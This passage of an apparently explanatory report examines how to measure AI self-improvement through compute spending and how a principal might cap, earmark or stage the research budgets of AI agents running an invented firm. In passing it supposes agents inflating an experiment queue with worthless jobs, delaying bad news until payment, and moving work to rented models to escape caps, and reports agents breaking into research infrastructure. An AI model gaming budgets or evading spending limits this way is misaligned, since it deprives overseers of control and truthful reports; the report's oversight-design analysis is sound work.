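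Faster coding alone produces a much smaller speedup in overall progress. *My picture of the present in AI* estimated earlier in 2026 that AI made engineering 1.6 times as fast but overall progress only about 1.15 times as fast.

### How much of the speed-up came from compute

Tadepalli objects that METR ruled out training compute but not R&D compute, most of which goes to experiments. If Anthropic expanded R&D compute in proportion to training compute, the formula's exponents imply that AI deserves 55% of the credit and compute 45%. Splitting METR's 80% this way attributes 44% of the total to AI and 36% to compute, with the remaining 20% due to other causes.

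Some of the employees METR interviewed seem to support this. One said that people could now "spam 10 ideas" and see what worked, and another was no longer held back by code, only by ideas and compute. The quotations come from Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of Tadepalli's post.

The split depends on several assumptions:

- *The price of more chips.* Tadepalli assumes that it stays constant, which he concedes is probably wrong. If each doubling of research compute doubled the cost of the next chip-hour, Anthropic would add less, and AI's part of their combined credit would be 78%. By Tadepalli's own figures, it reaches 80% only if that cost rises about 2.5 times with each doubling.
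- *How fast compute moves.* For AI to earn 80%, Anthropic would have to have made less than a third of the most profitable adjustment after a full year. Tadepalli finds this hard to believe of a company for which dividing compute is a constant concern.
- *The exponents.* A firm that spends efficiently divides its budget between labour and compute in proportion to their exponents. Anthropic's R&D compute cost $4.1 billion in 2025 and its staff at most about $2.9 billion, which suggests a labour exponent of 0.42 or less. That would give compute even more of the credit.

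METR and Tadepalli may also mean different things by "due to AI". Tadepalli suspects that METR credited the extra compute to AI because the compute would have been of little use without it. In the joint-cost example, doubling both labour and compute raises the pace by 100%. AI accounts for 46 percentage points of that if it is added before the compute and 63 if it is added after, for an average of 55. But if Anthropic bought the extra compute only because AI had made it worth buying, AI caused the whole gain.

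Public figures suggest that Anthropic added less compute than Tadepalli's argument implies. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's compute spending rose from $433 million in 2023 to nearly $40 billion a year by the third quarter of 2026. That spending grew roughly fourfold a year both before and after the acceleration, so research compute could have risen far above its old trend only if its share of the total had risen a lot. If the share rose from the leaked 60% in 2025 to 70% in 2026, near the top of what Anthropic's filing suggests, research compute would be 17% above trend. By the formula, that would increase the pace by about 7%, roughly a tenth of what a doubling requires. Tadepalli could reply that total compute would have grown more slowly if AI hadn't made research so productive.

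The reports from staff support the same conclusion. If AI had multiplied labour by 12 and Anthropic had scaled up its research compute to match, the formula would predict progress 12 times as fast, far more than METR measured. Either the staff are overestimating, or compute didn't keep up, or ideas have become much harder to find. METR might have found out more, but partway through the visit Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides compute between capability and safety work.

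The dispute bears on whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress" in its safety policy. By Cotra's account, the threshold requires progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and the cause must plausibly be AI rather than faster growth in compute or other inputs. Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed it, but the company would have a better case that it hasn't if much of the speed-up came from research compute. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that models from July had already crossed an early warning threshold, though it agrees that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

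### Metrics for automated research

Chan and colleagues propose 14 measures of how far AI has automated AI research and with what effects. Two of them resemble the self-improvement share. The *distribution of compute usage* is how R&D compute is divided among activities, and they expect automation to shift it towards internal inference. The *capital share* is compute spending as a percentage of all AI R&D spending, and it should rise as AI systems replace paid researchers. Chan and colleagues think companies could track both fairly easily, and suggest that governments collect them confidentially, perhaps publishing only industry totals.

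The capital share can rise by the same amount whether or not research speeds up. Suppose a company spends $55 million on researchers and $45 million on compute, so its capital share is 45%. AI then doubles each researcher's output, and the company doubles its compute spending to $90 million. Its capital share rises to 62% and its research goes twice as fast. If it had instead laid off half its researchers and kept the same amount of compute, its capital share would also have risen to 62%, but its research would have gone no faster.

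The capital share can't give early warning at Ostler. Agents already do all the research there, so the share starts at about 100% and can't rise. It can give warning only while an organization is still replacing people with agents.

Chan and colleagues want companies to combine several measures for reasons like this. Headcount, for instance, may stay high or even grow until automation is nearly complete, because people become more valuable while they do the parts of the work that AI can't. Their measure of compute efficiency tracks progress directly but doesn't show whether AI caused it.

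Anthropic has published a more direct measure of how much of its AI research is done by AI. In its July snapshot, Claude led 26% of the company's AI R&D. Mowshowitz quotes Benjamin Todd, who extrapolated Anthropic's data and concluded that Claude would be leading the company's research by mid-2027. That forecast extends far beyond the data, and deciding whether Claude "led" a project requires judgement, unlike counting chip-hours. Still, a figure like this could rise from 26% to 50% while the share of compute used for research stayed flat.

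### How the share can miss a speed-up

Growth in customer use can lower the share even while research accelerates. Suppose Ostler doubles its spending on experiments to $30 million in a year when the cost of answering passengers triples to $120 million. Its core share falls from 25% to 20%. Improving the model makes this more likely, because a better model attracts more customers, and serving them takes more chips. Todd points out in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that more revenue also means more money for compute. A fast-growing company can therefore greatly expand its research without giving it a larger share of spending.

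Internal inference can hide the change in a different way. In *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, Emberson values researchers' use of agents at the prices OpenAI charges customers. The heaviest users used more than $7,000 worth a day, according to The News International's *OpenAI reveals how much researchers spend on AI coding* (2026), though the median researcher had used agents very little at the start of the year.

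Ostler spends $250,000 a month ($3 million a year) on research agents that write code for experiments. If that spending doubled every month, it would reach $2 million a month after three months. A report that counted only experiments and the final run as self-improvement spending would show the share falling from 25% to 20%, because the agents' compute would make the total larger. If the report also counted the agents, the share would rise from 29% to 44%.

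Even a correct dollar figure can understate growth in research labour. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. If Ostler's chips improved at the same rate, the same amount of compute would do nearly 80% more agent work a year later.

### If compute is the bottleneck

A rising share could also mean that a shortage of compute is slowing the loop. *the software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* describes the disagreement among experts. Some expect AI systems to find better algorithms so quickly that several years of progress happen in one. Others expect a speed-up but think that scarce compute, or the difficulty of finding new algorithms, will keep it from becoming explosive. Chan and colleagues cite Erdil and Barnett (2025) and Whitfill and Wu (2025) on the possibility that compute will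 limit the speed-up.

The answer depends mainly on how well extra labour can make up for missing compute. Economists measure this with the *elasticity of substitution*, which is 1 in Greenblatt's formula. Labour is a poor replacement for compute when the elasticity is below 1 and a good one when it is above 1. The table holds R&D compute fixed and leaves the weights on the two inputs unchanged.

| Labour | Pace if elasticity is 0.5 | Pace if elasticity is 1 | Pace if elasticity is 2 |
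|---|---|---|---|
| Doubled | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Ten times | 2.0 | 3.5 | 4.8 |
| A hundred times | 2.2 | 12.6 | 35 |

With an elasticity of 0.5, the pace cannot exceed about 2.2, however many AI researchers there are. Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate the elasticity from AI companies' past spending on researchers and compute. They got opposite answers depending on whether their model included the growing size of frontier experiments.

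The outcomes are nearly the same when labour has only doubled, so early data can't settle the question. Measuring a doubling of progress wouldn't settle it either, because progress could double even in the first column if researchers worked ten times as fast.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports one reply, which is that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Anthropic redacted that analysis too. Tadepalli accepts the finding but thinks it holds only because Anthropic can keep adding research compute. Agents could also get more out of each chip by choosing better experiments or running smaller ones, though small experiments may not predict results in a large model.

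This makes a high share ambiguous for the pension fund. If compute stays fixed and labour grows tenfold, an extra chip-hour becomes 3.9 times as productive when the elasticity is 0.5, but only 2.2 times when it is 2. Ostler's agents would therefore gain most from extra chips when compute is holding progress back. If their spending on experiments rises but the models improve no faster, a bottleneck is more likely than runaway self-improvement.

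### What the record shows

No company has published figures for its research share over a long period, so the available test is crude. The table combines Epoch AI's estimates, leaked accounts and Anthropic's filing with the measures of progress closest to each company.

| Company and period | R&D share of compute | R&D compute | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | 74% | $5 billion | Loss falling by 0.022 a year |
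| OpenAI, 2025 | 50–62% | $9–11 billion | Little change until early 2026, then 0.156 a year |
| Anthropic, 2025 | 60% | $4.1 billion | Faster from October |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | More than half | At least $4.5 billion in six months | About twice the earlier pace |

OpenAI's share fell in the year before its pretraining loss began to improve seven times as fast, so a speed-up of that kind can happen without the share rising first. The speed-up may have come from larger training runs or better methods that people found, in which case it is weak evidence about recursive self-improvement. Anthropic's filing doesn't give an exact figure, so its share may have risen or fallen. Comparisons between companies don't support using the share as a warning sign either. Z.ai had the highest share of any company with usable figures, 95%, but was well behind the frontier.

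The amount spent on research did rise at both companies, but it had been growing quickly for years, and Anthropic's total shows no clear break around October 2025. A fund that issued a warning whenever research spending doubled would have issued one every year.

Output per engineer gives better early warning. At Anthropic, it stayed level from 2021 to 2024, began to climb in 2025 when Claude started running code, and rose faster in 2026. By the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer was merging eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. The climb seems to have begun before the acceleration that METR measured, but one company's history can't show how often such a rise occurs without an acceleration following it.

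Outsiders also received the compute figures too late to use them as a warning. Anthropic's accounts for the first half of 2026 became public in October, a year after the acceleration began. Dean and Larsen propose reports every two weeks, which would remove most of that delay.

### Research agents move first

At a company that still employs human researchers, spending on internal inference for research would probably rise first, because staff can start using agents within days, without waiting for a new budget or a delivery of chips. The agents' code then creates demand for experiments, and the company trains a model that scores better only after those experiments. The cost of the final training run is a poor signal, since a better method can make the run smaller.

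What OpenAI reported in 2026 fits the beginning of that sequence. *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, says that researchers were rapidly increasing their use of agents and running more experiments. It adds that overall progress probably won't keep pace with these measures. A November sequel with the same title compares agent use with the cost of human labour, which is useful to consider alongside the capital share.

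Agent use can also rise when research compute does not. The News International reports that after OpenAI's coding agents broke into its research infrastructure in July, the company paused reinforcement learning for two weeks and cut one class of chip allocation by 59%. Agent use kept rising. An auditor would have missed the pause if they tracked only agent use, and would have concluded that research was shrinking if they tracked only that class of chips.

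Ostler's agents already do all its research, so a handover of work from people can't cause a surge in their use. A better model might even do the same research with less inference. The earliest sign of recursive self-improvement at Ostler would be a growing queue of experiments waiting for chips. If the log records when agents submit each job as well as when it runs, the auditor can see the queue grow before Ostler's spending rises. The agents could inflate the queue with worthless jobs to justify a larger budget, so the auditor should run a random sample of the waiting experiments and check whether they yield improvements as often as earlier ones did.

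## Caps, earmarks and staged funding

If Ostler's agents spend heavily on research and produce little, the pension fund can restrict their budget. Principals have done this with human organizations for decades, by capping the percentage spent on an activity, reserving money for a stated purpose, or paying in instalments.

### The cap at US national laboratories

The US Department of Energy owns 17 national laboratories, and it or another sponsor orders most of their work. Under the Laboratory Directed Research and Development programme, each laboratory can also spend a limited share of its budget on projects that its own scientists propose. The Department of Energy's *Fiscal Year 2025 Report to Congress* (2026) traces the practice to the laboratories' first parent agency, which wanted them to keep talented people and respond quickly to new science. The money therefore improves the laboratory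 itself as well as producing results.

The cap depends on who chose a project, not on whether it is research. The usual definitions of R&D would count the $6 million that Ostler spent on experiments for the railway but miss most of the $12 million that its agents spent retraining their own model. A cap on self-chosen work would cover the retraining but not the railway experiments.

Congress sets the maximum that a laboratory can spend on its own ideas. A law for fiscal year 2006 set it at 8%, and Congress lowered it to 6% in 2014. For fiscal year 2016, Congress gave the three nuclear weapons laboratories a range of 5% to 7%, so they had a minimum as well as a maximum. Each laboratory raises the money by adding a percentage to the overhead it charges sponsors. The laboratory selects the projects, but the department has to agree to each one before work starts, and finance officers certify that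 the laboratory stayed within the limit.

| Fiscal year 2025 | Self-chosen research | Share of other costs |
|---|---|---|
| Three weapons laboratories | $669 million | 5.6% |
| Other 14 laboratories | $337 million | 2.9% |
| All 17 | $1,007 million | 4.25% |

The money paid for 2,648 projects, or about $380,000 each. At that cost, Ostler's $20 million would pay for about 53 projects a year, few enough for an auditor to approve individually.

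How tight the cap is depends partly on its detailed rules. The percentage's denominator excludes the self-chosen research itself, so Ostler's $20 million is 25% of its total compute spending but 33% by this method. Congress has also barred the weapons laboratories from using this money for general overhead. If a $10 million budget used to include $2 million of overhead, a laboratory can now spend that $2 million on research under the same cap, and other programmes pay the overhead. Another law applies the maximum to each programme separately, because a cap on the average would let a laboratory charge one sponsor 2% and another 10%.

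The cap doesn't seem to limit spending at most laboratories. Thirteen of the 17 spent less than 4%. GAO's *Federal Research* (2004), a report by Congress's auditing agency, found that nine large laboratories spent about 4.5% in 2003, when the maximum charge was 6%. The share has hardly changed since, although the maximum rose to 8% and fell again. One likely reason is that sponsors see the charge. Outside sponsors accounted for $1.4 billion of Sandia's costs in 2025, so at Sandia's average rate they paid about $77 million towards research that Sandia chose. Laboratories have to state this charge in every proposal to another federal agency, and Ostler could do the same in its bills to the railway.

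Reviews of the programme have been mostly favourable. GAO's *National Laboratories* (2001) found that projects met the department's guidelines but reporting on their results could improve. *DOE Lab-Directed R&D Program Praised in Official Review* (Ambrose, 2017) reports that an advisory panel that year called the programme rigorously overseen and useful for recruiting and keeping staff. In 2015, the programme paid for at least some of the working time in 16.2% of positions at the weapons laboratories, according to a GAO count cited by Exchange Monitor.

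A tighter cap might have stopped valuable work. IFP's *Lab-Directed R&D at the National Labs* (2025) credits the programme with funding early research behind the gene-editing tool CRISPR, though one famous success is weak evidence about the average project. The Bipartisan Policy Center cites a national commission that blamed the department's micromanagement for a loss of trust and wanted the programme strengthened. None of this shows that 6% is the right cap, and GAO's *Federal Research* (2016) noted that two comparable defence programmes had lower limits.

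### Defence contractors' own research

Defence contractors also do research of their own choosing, and the Pentagon repays part of the cost through the overhead on its contracts. If a contractor spends $100 million on such research and Pentagon contracts bear 70% of its overhead, the Pentagon repays about $70 million.

A 1970 law required the Pentagon to put a ceiling on the amount each contractor could include, according to GAO's *Government Contracting* (1992). Officials negotiated ceilings with the large contractors and reviewed their research plans. Projects also had to have a potential relationship to a military function, but that test was too vague to have any measurable effect on payments. Officials often agreed on a ceiling only after the contractor had begun spending.

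These ceilings limited only what the Pentagon repaid, so a contractor that expected a project to win future business could spend more and cover the excess from its profits. The same arrangement could work at Ostler if the railway's fee depended on costs. The railway might agree to repay up to $10 million of research spending a year, and the pension fund would decide whether any research beyond that was worth paying for.

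Congress dismantled the system in the early 1990s. It widened the test to cover work of "potential interest" to the Pentagon and ended the advance agreements and formal reviews. Ceilings rose by 5% a year during a three-year transition and then disappeared. GAO's *IR&D/B&P Cost Principle Revisions* (1992) found that the new rules raised the maximum repayment and helped reduce the misclassification of contract costs. A ceiling gives a contractor a reason to record its own research as contract work, much as Chinese firms relabelled costs to reach a tax threshold, and a higher ceiling weakens that reason.

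GAO also warned that research costs might rise sharply and would need close oversight. But just as the limit on this spending was about to end, the Pentagon's auditors were planning to stop the annual report that provided much of the data on it. GAO warned that without those figures, the department would have little assurance that the programme was working as intended.

By 2020 the Pentagon was repaying contractors $4 billion to $5 billion a year for research projects without knowing how the projects fitted its plans, according to GAO's *Defense Science and Technology* (2020). Repayments had grown by about 12% a year from 2014 to 2018, compared with 5% for the Pentagon's science and technology budget. The Pentagon's database didn't record the full cost of each project. GAO checked all 2,242 projects that contractors completed in 2018 and found that 38% matched one of the Pentagon's ten modernization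 priorities. The low share is weak evidence of waste, because projects didn't have to match and many must have begun before the Pentagon set those priorities.

In November 2016, the Pentagon tried a lighter control, requiring large contractors to discuss each project with a Pentagon official before starting it if they wanted repayment. Contractors complained about the burden, and the Pentagon dropped the requirement in September 2017 (Inside Government Contracts, 2017). A 2016 law leaves it to the contractor's own chief executive to determine that research will advance the Pentagon's needs. The equivalent at Ostler would be asking the agents whether their research serves the fund.

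Contractors have a reason to choose useful projects, because the Pentagon is often their main or only customer and can buy from someone else. Ostler has that reason mainly when its contract is close to renewal.

### Money reserved for a purpose

A principal can also leave self-improvement uncapped and reserve money for other things. Under a rule that dates from 1809, US federal agencies may spend an appropriation only on the purpose for which Congress provided it. An agency can pay for anything that reasonably contributes to that purpose, unless a law forbids it or another appropriation covers it. An AI-run agency could argue that a better model contributes to everything it does, so the general rule would hardly restrict its spending on self-improvement.

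A specific appropriation is stricter. If Congress gave the agency $5 million to develop its models, the agency could not spend more on them from its general budget, even after the $5 million ran out. But Congress has to put the restriction in the law. In *Lincoln v. Vigil* (1993), the Supreme Court refused to review the Indian Health Service's decision to end a programme for children with disabilities, because Congress had funded the service with a lump sum and never reserved money for that programme by law.

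The national laboratories show how loosely an organization can satisfy a purpose rule. A 2002 law bars the use of Homeland Security money for self-chosen research unless it supports that department's missions. The laboratories sort their projects by relevance to defence, non-defence and homeland security sponsors. In 2025 they found that they had spent at least as much on research relevant to each group as that group had paid in, according to the Department of Energy. But one project can count for all three groups. If each group pays $10 million, a laboratory can spend $10 million on a project relevant to all three and $20 million on defence alone, and still meet this test.

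Reserved money can also free up other money. Suppose the railway pays Ostler an extra $10 million a year that Ostler may use only to answer passengers, and Ostler already spends $40 million a year on that. Ostler can spend the new money on passengers, move $10 million of its ordinary revenue to experiments, and produce invoices to prove that it obeyed the restriction. Passengers get nothing extra, and spending on experiments and the next model rises from $20 million to $30 million. To prevent this, the railway would have to require Ostler to keep spending $40 million of its own on passengers, but that requirement is unreasonable if answering them becomes cheaper.

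### Releasing money in stages

Venture capitalists usually fund a start-up in rounds and can refuse to pay for the next one. In *Optimal Investment, Monitoring, and the Staging of Venture Capital*, Paul Gompers (1995) studied 794 venture-backed firms. Investors checked on firms more often in industries with fewer tangible assets and higher research spending, where they would recover less if a firm failed. A model that goes out of date within a year has little resale value, so this pattern suggests short funding stages for Ostler.

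Suppose a $20 million research project has a 50% chance of proving worthless after the first $5 million. If the fund pays in four equal stages and stops after a bad first result, it spends $12.5 million on average instead of $20 million. To do this, the fund needs a way to detect a bad result, such as testing the agents' accuracy on old refund cases they haven't seen.

Investors can also tie control to results. In *Financial Contracting Theory Meets the Real World*, Steven Kaplan and Per Strömberg (2003) examined 213 investments in 119 companies. Many of the contracts gave investors more control if the company did badly and founders more if it did well. The fund could take over Ostler's research budget in the same way whenever accuracy fell below an agreed level. These studies describe what experienced investors do, but they don't prove that staging makes research more productive, because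 the firms that received more rounds were often the ones already doing well.

Staged funding can favour projects that show results before the next payment, even if a slower project would be worth more. The agents also have a reason to delay reporting bad news until the payment arrives. The fund can't stop paying if the agents have signed a five-year lease for chips, so it would need to approve long contracts as well as research budgets.

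A principal worried about losing control of AI would make each payment depend on evidence that people can still monitor and correct the agents. A performance test is the wrong condition for this principal because the systems improving fastest would get the most money.

### OpenAI's 20% pledge

OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) promised a minimum amount of compute instead of setting a maximum. It announced a team to work on controlling AI systems much smarter than people, and committed "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to that work.

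OpenAI disbanded the team within a year. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, cites six people familiar with the team's work, who said it never received close to 20%. Managers set compute budgets every quarter and routinely refused the team's requests for more. Tech Brew relays a later New Yorker report that the team got about 1% to 2%, on the oldest hardware. Kahn's sources were anonymous, and OpenAI didn't respond to his request for comment.

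The wording of OpenAI's July 2023 pledge made it hard to check. One of Kahn's sources said nobody told the team whether it meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or very little until the last year. "Secured to date" also fixed the amount when the pledge was made, so it became a smaller share of OpenAI's total compute as that total grew. OpenAI's capacity roughly tripled in 2025.

| Year | Compute used | Pledge read as 20 units a year | Pledge read as 5 units a year |
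|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 20% | 5% |
| 2 | 300 | 7% | 1.7% |
| 3 | 900 | 2.2% | 0.6% |
| 4 | 2,700 | 0.7% | 0.2% |

A company could therefore keep a "20%" promise while devoting less than 1% of its compute to the work by the fourth year.

It was also unclear which teams should receive the compute. In the announcement, OpenAI called the new team its main bet but expected many other teams to contribute, so it could give the team less than 20% without literally breaking the pledge. According to NDTV, after US senators asked in a letter what percentage went to safety research, Altman described the promise in August 2024 as at least 20% for "safety efforts across the entire company". That is broader than the original announcement, in which OpenAI described the team's work as additional to its existing work on the safety of current models.

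The broader version could include routine monitoring. *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026) reports OpenAI's statement that a new monitoring system adds about 20% to the compute used by the work it covers. If the system covered half of a company's compute, monitoring would take about 9% of the new total. A company that counted monitoring toward a 20% target would be almost halfway there without doing any research on controlling smarter systems.

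The four years end in July 2027, so nobody can yet show that OpenAI has broken the literal promise. A checkable pledge would name the unit, the total, the period and which jobs count. Ostler could promise, for example, that safety research will use at least 10% of its H100-equivalent hours every quarter, as classified by an outside auditor.

EconoTimes reports that Anthropic's September 2026 post discussed reserving compute for safety and limiting the share available to AI research agents. At Ostler, agents do all the research, so limiting their share would cap all research.

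### What compute caps would have stopped

A cap reduces spending more reliably than it reduces progress. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogues 36 methods used to pretrain Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two openly available models. Barnett used the papers that introduced each method to estimate how many operations the experiments took and how powerful the hardware was.

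About half of the 36 methods would have been possible under a cap equal to the compute used to train GPT-2, a 2019 model, or under a limit of eight H100 chips. Nine needed almost no operations, because they did the same calculations more efficiently and could be checked without training a model. The experiments behind the transformer, the design that nearly all language models now use, took about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations. By Denain and Wu's formula, one H100 running at 35% of its peak speed could do that many in 32 hours, for about $50.

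Barnett's estimate has errors in both directions. Researchers under a cap would probably run smaller experiments and stop bad ones earlier, so more than half of the methods might have survived. But the papers leave out many failed experiments and later tests on large models, and a cap might have prevented those. The count also gives a minor improvement the same weight as the transformer, and it excludes post-training methods and the private research of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic.

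Caps may work better in future because new methods increasingly need more computation. The number of operations needed for a new method grew about 2.5-fold a year, excluding methods that needed almost none. If the trends continue, the typical method in 2028 will need about 1,000 H100s. Barnett still concludes that caps alone are unlikely to slow progress dramatically.

Greenblatt's formula for research progress also suggests that cutting R&D compute would have a partial effect. A cut to 30% of the former level, roughly the cut in Dean and Larsen's illustration of a slowdown, would make software progress about 40% slower if research labour stayed the same. Better agents could offset the slowdown by supplying 2.7 times as much labour.

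### Limits when rivals have none

A research cap can harm a company much more when it applies only to that company than when it applies to all companies. Quill, an invented AI company, gains 0.6% in sales from 1% more research, and two-thirds of that gain comes from rivals. With one-year models and no cap, it sells $1 billion a year and earns $200 million after research and its investors' 10% return. If a 9% cap applied only to Quill, its sales would eventually fall to about $190 million and its profit to $77 million. If every company had the same cap, Quill would sell $760 million and earn $304 million. These figures come from extrapolating a simple formula a long way, but they show why managers might oppose a cap on their own company and support one on the whole industry.

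| Limit | What the principal must be able to measure | If rivals have no limit |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage cap | Who chose each job, and total spending | Can cost the firm its customers |
| Ceiling on repayment | Research costs in the customer's bill | Workable, because owners can pay for more |
| Reserved money | Spending on the purpose before and after | Workable, but it may limit very little |
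| Staged funding | Progress at each stage | Suitable if payments can keep up with rivals |
| Minimum for safety | Which jobs are safety work, and total compute | Takes chips that rivals can use for capability |
| Absolute compute cap | All chips, including rented ones | Can leave the firm behind |

Capability limits, such as OpenAI's proposed perplexity thresholds, don't require anyone to measure spending, but they also put a company at a disadvantage if its rivals ignore them.

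Spending can also move to suppliers. Under a cap, Ostler's agents could rent a stronger model or pay an outside firm to run their experiments. Renting may suit the fund if it wants to save money, but not if it wants to limit how capable the agents become. Dean and Larsen list outside compute and misclassified work among the loopholes that most worry them, because companies can drift into both without meaning to deceive anyone. They want each company to state explicitly that it does neither.
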